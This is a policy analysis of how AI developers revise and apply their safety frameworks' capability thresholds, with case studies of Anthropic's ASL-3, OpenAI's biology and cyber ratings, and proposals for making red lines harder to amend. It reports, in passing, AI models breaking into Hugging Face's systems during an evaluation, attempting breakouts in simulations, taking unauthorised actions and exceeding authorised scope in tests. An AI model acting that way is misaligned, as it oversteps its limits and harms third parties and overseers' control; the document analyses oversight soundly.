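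Anthropic also changed the thresholds themselves. Version 3.0 had a threshold for AI that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support to make new chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, of 26 May, the AI has to be able to replace the scarce specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. That requires a more capable model, but the weapons now only have to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, so readers can't tell from the text whether a given model would reach the new threshold sooner or later than the old one. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to track the danger better.

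Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research twice, in April and July. These changes matter because the threshold defines the "highly capable" models to which the company's remaining commitments to delay apply. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to reach the threshold. Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or AI progress could run at twice both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, with automation as a plausible cause. If researchers would normally increase a model's effective scale ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold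 increase.

Anthropic also decided that the threshold does not count AI tools merely offsetting a slowdown, a case that had come up in internal discussion. If AI research would otherwise have slowed to half its earlier pace, and AI tools kept it at full pace, the tools would have doubled its speed relative to what it would have been, but without any visible acceleration. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of a runaway process in which AI improves itself ever faster, and steady progress does not show that such a process has begun.

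The reasoning is clear, and the fixed comparison with past progress is more precise than Google DeepMind's "historical rates". Still, the company defined the condition three ways in five months, while its models were becoming more useful for research, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If people who work on the question every day keep finding cases they had not considered, the earlier wording was probably unclear, but those same people would have to delay a model that crossed the threshold.

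Anthropic published redlines, marked-up copies that show every edit, for these later revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu went through the redline for version 3.1 and found five material changes, all of them marked. A reader relying only on Anthropic's written summaries would have missed two of them. A redline doesn't show which edits matter, and doesn't always show whether they strengthen or weaken the policy, but a determined reader can work that out.

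### Learning or evasion

A company can produce the same document whether it is learning or evading a commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that a developer may weaken its public text while its internal practice improves, or the reverse. A few signs help distinguish learning from evasion, although none is reliable alone.

If developers were only correcting mistakes, one might expect them to find some thresholds too loose and others too strict. Zhu's 75 percent suggests that they mostly find thresholds too strict, which is some evidence of motivated reasoning. However, the first frameworks may have been unusually ambitious, because the companies wrote them when the promises required little of them. In that case, even an impartial reviser would mostly loosen the thresholds.

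Whether a developer disclosed a change is weaker evidence of its motives than it seems. Anthropic openly explained its May 2025 change to the security standard, but the timing still makes it one of the most suspicious changes in the record. A developer might also leave a harmless correction out of a changelog through carelessness. Disclosure lets outsiders examine a change, but they still have to judge the reason for it.

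One test of a redraft is whether the company could have given the same reason for it when it wrote the commitment. Anthropic's downgrade of the self-replication threshold does fairly well on this test, since the company said it had picked the threshold provisionally and had since studied the danger. The change to the security standard does worse. A second test is whether the new criterion is at least as easy to check as the one it replaced. Google DeepMind's new baseline and xAI's unspecified margin fail this test, while Anthropic's July definition of automated research partly passes.

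The most direct way to check whether a revision affected a launch decision would be to apply both versions of the threshold to the same model. If the model passes both, the revision did not affect the decision, whatever its motive. If it passes only the new version, the company has to defend the change knowing that a specific launch depends on it. Clinical researchers do something similar when they report the original primary outcome alongside the one they now prefer. For the security standard, Anthropic would have had to state in May 2025 whether it could have met the version it had just replaced. In the changelog, it explained why protection against insiders was unnecessary, but did not say whether it had that protection.

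## When an AI threshold stays in place, does it change the decision?

A developer can leave its threshold unchanged and still launch on schedule if the wording is loose enough. Premise 3 was that criteria set early are specific enough to constrain the later decision. We can now check this against a few real decisions, because since 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI have reached some of their own thresholds, or thought they might have. Nobody can observe what the companies would have done without a threshold, and in most of these cases they had at least one other good reason to make the same decision.

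### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. Competitors were preparing new models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision to delay painful.

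If the model had reached ASL-3, Anthropic would have had to add protections or use a stopgap, such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing it. The policy therefore gave the staff's warning definite consequences. But a cautious company might well have spent a week on tests anyway, and the results allowed the launch. Outsiders can't tell whether people with no launch pending would have interpreted them the same way.

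Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because its policy required them unless it could show that a model was far enough from the threshold.

Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on carrying out the policy, has given the most detailed account of what this changed. Protecting a model against jailbreaks took much more than a good filter. Engineers had to build the filters into Anthropic's production systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, rule on exemption requests, and make sure that partners offering the models on their own platforms ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something very like the policy. Later, when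 staff considered loosening a filter, someone would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report on the safeguards.

That is fairly good evidence that the threshold constrained the company, although it comes from someone who helped run the policy. Anthropic would presumably have built some filters without it, but might not have got so many departments to cooperate. Karnofsky himself was unsure whether the result justified the effort.

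The security half of ASL-3 worked less well because employees disagreed about what it required. Some thought Anthropic was trying to stop even sophisticated technical staff with authorised access from stealing a model's weights, while others thought the standard did not cover such people. Karnofsky considered the stricter goal unrealistic in the time available. He thought Anthropic probably met the weaker one even without its new limits on how quickly data could leave its systems, which had taken much of the effort to meet the standard.

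### OpenAI's biology rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of capability, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it meaningfully helps a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline does not rise as AI models improve. Before releasing such a model, the company must have security controls and safeguards against misuse that meet its High standard.

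In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and treated it as High in biology. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice enough to meet that threshold, and called the rating a precaution. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had already set out plans in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, for stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security.

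The rating caused no visible delay, because the safeguards were ready at launch. The threshold may be the reason they were ready, since the framework has OpenAI start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross it. But Anthropic had activated its own protections two months earlier, and OpenAI would have looked careless if it had launched a comparable product without safeguards.

Both companies acted because they could not rule out the danger. NASA's managers had reversed this burden of proof the night before Challenger's launch. OpenAI's framework did not require such strictness. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, and can ask for more research if it is unsure. OpenAI could have launched the product on the grounds that the model had not been shown to be High, and few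 outsiders could have proved it wrong.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's response to a Critical rating is much stricter. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model is rated Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

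GPT-6 Astra was the first test of this rule. In July 2026, while Astra was in development, other OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation of their hacking skills.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| July | Paused model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements |
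| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |

(Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.)

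Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI's own accounts attribute less of it to the threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the two-week pause as a step the company took after the incident to harden its training systems. A company whose models had just attacked another firm would probably have paused something even without a published framework.

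OpenAI's added precautions for Astra are easier to attribute to the threshold. After the incident, OpenAI required close monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model, used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. On 7 August, it extended this monitoring to all of Astra's tool use because Astra might be Critical. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The company also applied its strictest security requirements to all Astra work. On 18 August, a significant number of tasks were still waiting because they did not yet meet those requirements.

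However, OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra where the new controls were in place. On a strict reading this was allowed, because the halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and in August OpenAI had said only that Astra might have. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI called the assessment preliminary and was still working towards a final decision. OpenAI announced that decision on 1 September and said in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient, so there was no publicly visible period in which Astra was a Critical model without approved safeguards.

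The framework was also unfinished. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet described what a Critical standard would contain, and expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it was still promising to revise the document. The published text gave outsiders nothing to compare OpenAI's new internal requirements with, though OpenAI could reply that those requirements were the standard.

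### An honest finding and an easier question

OpenAI seems to have judged Astra's abilities fairly. The model scored 100 percent on a public test of developing attacks from known flaws. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. During this test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

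A company trying to avoid the threshold could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems, or that the presence of experts meant the model had not worked alone. OpenAI made neither argument in public. But its commercial interest was mixed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regarded sales of AI for defending against cyberattacks as a critical revenue stream. A Critical rating brings delay and restrictions, but it is also evidence to those customers that the model is exceptionally good at finding flaws. A high rating for helping novices make biological weapons would not help sales in this way.

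Once OpenAI had accepted the rating, the release decision depended on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the framework sets no overall figure for that. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, and filters and monitoring add further protection, but readers can't tell whether the remaining 8.5 percent is acceptable. The framework has OpenAI choose a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but OpenAI did not publish the level below which it would not have released Astra.

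The results on Astra's own behaviour have a similar gap. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's comparison shows that the new model improved on the old one, but not whether it improved enough. The wish to launch is most likely to bias that second judgement. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

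Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features at first. Those features were presumably valuable to the customers OpenAI was courting. So the threshold probably changed how OpenAI developed and sold Astra, and it may have delayed the release by some weeks, but it did not prevent the release by the time it formally applied.

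### Pressure on the findings

Anthropic's old policy would have been much harder to follow at its higher thresholds. One covered more serious help with chemical and biological weapons, and another covered the automation of AI research. Staff generally understood both to require protecting the model's weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would cross these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights that well in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the products so severely that the effect would be similar.

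Everyone involved knew that a finding of danger could badly damage the company. Karnofsky wrote that there seemed to be "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure and wished it were not there.

This is the most direct testimony from inside an AI developer that a commercial stake puts pressure on judgements about danger, but Karnofsky was arguing for replacing the policy, and the pressure was one of his reasons. His assurance about the calls appears sincere, but it proves little, because the sale agents in the experiments on conflicts of interest badly underestimated their own bias.

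Karnofsky's account also complicates the argument for red lines, because the pressure he describes came from the red line as well as from the market. Without the promise to pause, a finding that a model was dangerous would have embarrassed Anthropic and perhaps led to new rules for some products, but the promise meant that the finding could have stopped the company's work. A severe response gives staff a stronger reason to build safeguards, but also a stronger reason to find that the model doesn't need them. Karnofsky thought it would be easier to be honest in the new Risk Reports because their conclusions don't trigger drastic consequences.

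Anthropic and OpenAI have said that a model might have crossed a threshold when the safeguards were ready or a few weeks away. Neither has reported crossing one that would have required a pause of years. There are only a handful of cases, and the simplest explanation may be that no model has yet been capable enough to cross such a threshold. Even so, the honest findings of 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence about what a company would find if the answer could close down its main business.

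Fixing the tests in advance would leave less room for this pressure, but both companies have stopped short of fully doing so. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. OpenAI sets scores beforehand that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, but its Safety Advisory Group can weigh other evidence, including sometimes justified doubts about whether the tests are sound.

### A threshold nobody can measure

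OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself leaves more to judgement than its threshold for hacking. A model is Critical if it amounts to "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it causes a generational improvement in models in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation and four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The response is again to halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

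*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online post, argues that nobody could establish when the line has been crossed. OpenAI does not define a generation or say how to compare one release with another, and "several months" could mean three or eight. The post cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that training methods become twice as efficient every 4.5 to 14.3 months. If researchers are uncertain by a factor of three about one of the best-measured trends in the field, they may struggle to recognise a fivefold acceleration in a trend that is less clearly defined.

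The post also argues that the threshold comes too late. If "several months" means six, a developer moving at five times the 2024 pace would make 30 months of progress before it had to stop, and more if the pace kept rising. The post points out that outside organisations tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement.

The objection about timing is strong. The claim that the threshold is unmeasurable is slightly overstated. If a company's new models suddenly started arriving every four weeks, each as big a step as o3, the company would find it hard to deny that something had changed. But in less extreme cases two honest evaluators could easily disagree, so the threshold fails the standard suggested in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. A company under pressure could claim for a long time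 that its latest model was only half a generation better.

As a replacement, the post suggests stopping when models succeed half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person two months, as measured by an independent body. This is much more precise, but it would still need a large set of realistic two-month tasks, which would be expensive to write and time, and someone would have to decide whether they resembled AI research. Outsiders could at least argue about a public number.

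### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A looser phrase in the same framework led to a public dispute in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards the framework required against misalignment, in which a model acts in ways its developer did not intend, without any malicious user. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken the California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

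OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had "long-range autonomy", meaning it could carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

In the risk column of its table for the High cybersecurity level, OpenAI says that a model capable of long-range autonomy might get past the company's own technical controls and undermine its efforts to manage every other risk. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. A later table, on capabilities that OpenAI is still studying, lists a possible response to long-range autonomy, which is to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High or Critical in any category.

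The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better. A condition in the description of a risk does not normally limit the requirement printed beside it, and OpenAI could have repeated the condition if it wanted it to apply. OpenAI's account of the requirement's purpose is still plausible, because a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to escape its controls. However, OpenAI offered this reading for a model it had already decided to release. It also made the requirement depend on an ability whose threat model, according to OpenAI's own framework, was not yet mature.

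Unlike NASA's managers, OpenAI had to defend its reinterpretation in public, because an outside group could read the table and had a law to cite. The published wording was specific enough to expose the disagreement but too vague to settle it.

The July incident gave the dispute more weight. OpenAI acknowledged that before the Hugging Face attack it had not monitored all the training and other runs in which its models used tools. It later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack, but those safeguards were not protecting the research systems where it began. This does not show that the disputed requirement would have prevented the attack, since OpenAI might have argued that an evaluation is not a "large-scale internal deployment".

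### Pauses that no threshold required

Some of the most costly restraint of 2026 did not come from a threshold. After Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions in tests, the company paused training in some environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around them. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before the arrangement ended.

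In late September, according to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company held the model back to meet its safety standards. No threshold in OpenAI's framework concerns staying within scope. But a model as good at hacking as Astra would have needed adequate safeguards against misalignment before release, so the framework may have contributed to the decision without determining it.

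Anthropic then postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the delay as a voluntary measure that Amodei announced alongside a trial 14-day waiting rule for new models. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It continued small-scale research, and would delay pretraining further if its security and safety work was not good enough by January.

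These decisions weaken the case that a company needs a preset threshold before it will give something up. Shelving a finished model is a bigger sacrifice than anything ASL-3 or the biology rating visibly required. But the decisions mostly followed incidents that had already alarmed the public, when caution also helped a company's reputation. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic now seemed to be competing to look the most careful about safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. The same companies might be less willing to hold back a model with mixed test results and no press attention.

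Discretionary pauses also have no fixed end. In August, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said training would remain stopped for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The company wrote those requirements during the pause and decided when it had met them, so no outsider could have called it a broken promise if training had restarted a week early. With Astra's Critical rating, critics can at least check OpenAI's actions against the word "halt".

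### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's delay is especially hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the training begin. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the decision.

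The same post gives a good reason to believe the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights. A company risks legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus, but normally not for one in an essay by its chief executive. The prospectus can't show how much the delay cost, or whether training would otherwise have started on time, since technical problems or a shortage of computing power could also have held it up.

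Outsiders know more about Astra, because OpenAI published test results alongside its own threshold. They still rely on the company to tell them when it first suspected a Critical capability, what work it allowed to continue and how much risk it accepted at release. Both companies have promised to let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the promise but reported that neither was giving the full access it had described, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also found no explanation of why Amodei expected to notice and stop if Anthropic could no longer build its models safely. An evaluator with full access could have recorded the November date before Anthropic moved it, and read the first internal reports on Astra before anyone had decided how to classify the findings.

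## What would make a red line harder to revise?

A red line needs some protection against amendment by the developer that wrote it. An evaluator working inside the developer can report a broken red line, but if the developer amends the line before crossing it, there is only the amendment to report.

A company that cares only about cost will keep a red line when amending it would cost more than the company would gain by crossing it. Suppose the specialists' trial would delay the invented company's May launch by 12 weeks, at $20 million a week, so launching on time is worth $240 million. Suppose also that amending the red line would cost $60 million, because some customers would leave and some employees would resign.

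| Obstacle to amending | Gain from amending | Cost of amending | What the company does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A board vote | $240m | $60m | Amends |
| A board vote and an even chance of a $1m fine | $240m | $60.5m | Amends |
| Ten weeks' public notice | $40m | $60m | Keeps the line |
| A $200m payment to charity | $240m | $260m | Keeps the line |
| Ten weeks' notice, when the line requires a two-year pause | $1,880m | $60m | Amends |

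A fine has to be large to change the decision. A notice period reduces the gain from revising the red line, because the launch has to wait until the amendment takes effect. Twelve weeks' notice would remove that gain, however valuable the model was. But ten weeks' notice removes little of the gain from avoiding a pause of years, and Karnofsky feared a pause that long at Anthropic's higher thresholds.

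Executives who want to launch may also misjudge the cost, because nobody can measure damage to a reputation in advance. If they persuade themselves that the damage will come to $20 million, ten weeks' notice no longer stops them. A fixed payment or a date would be harder to misjudge.

The company could also reinterpret the red line. If it can announce that the biology exam never counted as evidence, and expects the resulting criticism to cost it only $10 million, it will launch in May even if the line is hard to amend. Making amendment harder therefore helps only if the company can't easily reinterpret the line.

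### Who can amend the rules now

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promised to publish each change before it took effect, but set no minimum notice period. The Trust had no veto, but the board had some reason to heed its advice because Anthropic designed the Trust to choose a majority of the directors.

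OpenAI amends the framework through much the same process it uses to decide whether to release a model. The people who decide on a release can therefore also change the rule that governs it, unless the board stops them.

Neither procedure makes it harder to amend a rule while a model is close to the threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI was revising its framework just after Astra had neared the Critical level for hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had good reason to revise the framework because the Critical standard was unfinished, but it would have followed the same procedure to loosen the threshold.

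Anthropic may soon face a similar situation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A doubling is one condition of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The threshold has other conditions, so METR's finding doesn't establish that Anthropic has reached it. Anthropic can redefine the threshold again by the procedure it used in April and July.

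### What the law adds

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But developers have thirty days after making a material change to publish and justify it, so a company could amend its framework, release a model and then explain the change, without needing anyone to accept the explanation.

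The European Union's code of practice requires more detailed and faster disclosure. Each updated framework must include a changelog explaining how and why it changed, and the developer must give the AI Office the update within five business days of confirming it. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue for breaking the Act. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, well above the value of the invented launch. But the Commission would have to show that the developer was handling serious risks inadequately, and a weaker framework might still be adequate.

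New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher maximum is about what the invented company loses each day it waits.

These laws mostly punish a company for breaking its framework or hiding a change, so they may encourage a company to weaken its framework openly before crossing the old line. They also give company lawyers a reason to leave promises out of the document the law covers. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirements, and Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that a developer will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

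According to Zhu, that compliance document has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from its host website. Readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but can't check that account against the old texts. California's thirty-day rule would be more useful if developers also had to keep every old version online.

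### Listing every changed commitment

Zhu argues that the law requires the wrong kind of document. Developers must justify changes to their frameworks, but readers also need to know what changed. Zhu therefore proposes that developers list each changed commitment. The list could show the old wording beside the new and state whether the change strengthens or weakens the commitment.

Zhu's data give some support to this idea. Developers that listed more separate items left fewer changes unidentified. A short list of headlines can obscure as many changes as an essay, and using a list instead of an essay made little difference. The two formats differed by only eight percentage points, which could easily be chance in a sample of eight revisions.

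A complete list would also need to define "material change." California's law uses the term without defining it, but legislators could borrow the definition Zhu used to count changes. Companies would still dispute borderline cases, but each dispute would have to be about a particular sentence.

Listing changes would make it harder for a company to weaken a commitment quietly. An outside group such as the Midas Project, which already logs edits to AI companies' policies, could check a list much faster than it could compare two long documents. But a list would have made no difference to Anthropic's most important amendment, the end of its promise to pause, because the company announced and defended that change at length.

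### Making amendment slower or more expensive

A company could require the consent of someone who gains nothing from a launch to revise a red line. Anthropic could give the Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over any weakening of its policy. This would be a small formal change, since the Trust can already request outside reviews of Risk Reports. The veto would offer little protection if the company could dismiss the trustees or controlled what they knew, as companies do with auditors. The FDA's staff were harder to dismiss, but critics thought that working so closely with Biogen had weakened their independence.

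A notice period doesn't require a trusted outsider. Once the company has announced an amendment, employees, customers and regulators have time to object before it takes effect. But the company can get around this by giving notice early. If it expects a model to cross the red line in May, it can announce the amendment in January, when few people outside the company know which model the change will help. Even then, it would be deciding before the final test results arrived, when its staff should be less biased.

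Under a stricter version, a developer would promise that each model will remain subject to the rules in force when its training began, so amendments would apply only to later models. The 27th Amendment to the US Constitution similarly delays changes to congressional pay until after the next House election, so representatives have to face the voters before they collect a rise.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 the same month. If a rule had limited the change to later models, Anthropic would have had to meet the broader standard for Opus 4, deliberately weaken the model or postpone its release.

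Even if amendments applied only to later models, the company would still decide what counts as a later model. It could stop training a model in April, train it a little further under a new name and apply the new rules. A developer that releases models every few months also always has another one coming, so an amendment that doesn't apply to the current model may still help a launch its staff already have in mind.

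The Twenty-Seventh Amendment delays changes to congressional pay until after the next House election, but members of Congress have found a way around this. Under a 1989 law, their pay rises automatically each year unless they block the increase, and a federal appeals court held in 1994 that these raises did not violate the amendment. AI developers can also write thresholds that change without a formal revision. Google DeepMind's comparison with "historical rates" of progress will shift each year, and so will any safeguard that depends on what competitors are doing.

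A company can also make its rules easy to tighten and hard to loosen. British gambling websites have to treat deposit limits this way. A customer can lower her limit immediately, but to raise it she has to wait at least 24 hours and then confirm the change. A developer could let its safety staff tighten a threshold immediately, but require outside consent or a long notice period to loosen it.

Someone then has to decide which changes loosen the rules. That is simple with money, but Anthropic's May 2026 change to its weapons threshold did both: it loosened the threshold by requiring a more capable model and tightened it by requiring a less destructive weapon. The company could treat every mixed change as a loosening, as Zhu did when counting. A harder problem is that a company may never adopt a strict rule if it can't easily undo it. Strotz's consistent planner, for example, promises only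 what she expects to do anyway.

Finally, a company could agree to pay a penalty for amending a red line. Boeing's contract with Southwest worked partly because Southwest wanted the money. An AI developer's customers would mostly want the model, so they might waive compensation for a weakened red line in return for early access. The money should go to someone with no use for the model, as the Philippine smokers' deposits went to charity. The developer would also have to set the penalty high enough, which John's savers often failed to do. A legislature could set the penalty instead, but so far legislatures have chosen amounts that a large developer would hardly notice.

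### Governments that bound their own budgets

Governments that have tried to restrain their own future spending have usually kept the power to change the rules. In December 1985 the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set annual limits on the federal deficit that fell to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the limit by more than $10 billion, spending cuts would follow automatically.

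By 1987 the government had little hope of meeting the $108 billion deficit limit for the following year. Congress passed a "Reaffirmation Act" that raised the limit to $144 billion and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993. In 1990 the forecast deficit was again far above the limit, and the automatic cuts would have been deeper than either party would accept. Congress abandoned the deficit limits and capped parts of its spending instead.

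The law imposed a severe, automatic penalty for crossing the limit, but Congress could raise the limit with little consequence. The deeper the cuts would have been, the more Congress gained by amending the law. A promise to pause AI development for years creates the same incentive to amend. A penalty protects a red line from its author only if it applies to amending the line as well as crossing it.

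Congress also reinterpreted the limits. They applied to forecasts, so the government could comply by using an optimistic forecast or by moving a military payday from one financial year to the next. The law may still have helped reduce the deficit, which fell by about $70 billion in 1987, although a tax reform that temporarily raised revenue explains part of the drop.

In 1997, Britain's chancellor, Gordon Brown, adopted a "golden rule" under which the government would, over an economic cycle, borrow only to invest. Day-to-day spending could exceed revenue in bad years if surpluses made up for it in good ones. The Treasury decided when a cycle began and ended.

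The Treasury had dated the start of the current cycle to 1999. In July 2005, when many economists outside government expected Brown to miss his target, it moved the start back to 1997. This brought earlier surpluses into the calculation, which made the rule easier to meet without changing its wording. The Treasury said that revised economic statistics justified the new date, and they may well have.

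In 2010 a new British government handed the official forecasts to an independent body, the Office for Budget Responsibility. Chancellors could no longer choose the forecasts that determined whether they had met their fiscal rules. But they could still replace the rules, and have done so several times. A developer that let outsiders apply its thresholds but kept the power to amend them might do the same.

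### Escape clauses

A company is more likely to keep a strict rule if it has a legitimate way to set the rule aside in an emergency. METR's 2023 clause for competition would have made such an exception hard to claim. A developer that continued because its rivals were dangerous would have to state that AI systems, including its own, posed immediate catastrophic risks, not merely "future hypothetical" ones. It would also have to work with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself. A company that only wanted to meet a May launch date would be unlikely to make that statement about its own product.

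Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) explains why allowing exceptions that carry a penalty can be better than allowing none. A government that controls inflation is always tempted to allow a little more of it to boost employment. If the public expects this, prices rise with no gain in employment. The government can avoid the problem by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but such a banker will do too little to protect jobs when a severe shock hits the economy. Lohmann proposes letting the government override the banker at a fixed penalty.

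As a simplification, suppose the harm from leaving the banker alone grows with the square of the shock, so that a shock of size 2 does 4 units of harm. If the penalty for an override is 16 units, the government will leave the banker alone for any shock smaller than 4. Raising the penalty to 64 raises that threshold to 8. Lohmann found that the best penalty is above zero but finite, because the government should resist ordinary temptation and still be able to act in a crisis.

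METR's humiliating announcement is a deterrent of this kind. OpenAI's clause about careless competitors is a weaker one, since it mainly requires OpenAI to assess the situation and publicly acknowledge that it has adjusted its safeguards. METR's announcement may have become less humiliating since 2023, because the heads of AI companies now often speak in public about catastrophic risks from their own technology.

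In Lohmann's model, the government and the central banker both know how large the shock is. But at an AI developer, the people who want to launch a model also judge how dangerous the competitor is. The Philippine savings bank avoided relying on its customers' own judgment by asking for a hospital bill or a death certificate. A developer could similarly ask an outside body to confirm that a rival was close to building a dangerous model, but that body would need access to the rival's work, which the rival has no reason to give.

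Lohmann's model also suggests that outsiders could misread an unused escape clause. In the model, the government never overrides the central banker, because when a large shock arrives he concedes just enough to keep it from stepping in. A safety team that knew executives could override it might likewise soften its findings, and the company could then truthfully report that it had never invoked the clause.

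### Limits that several companies share

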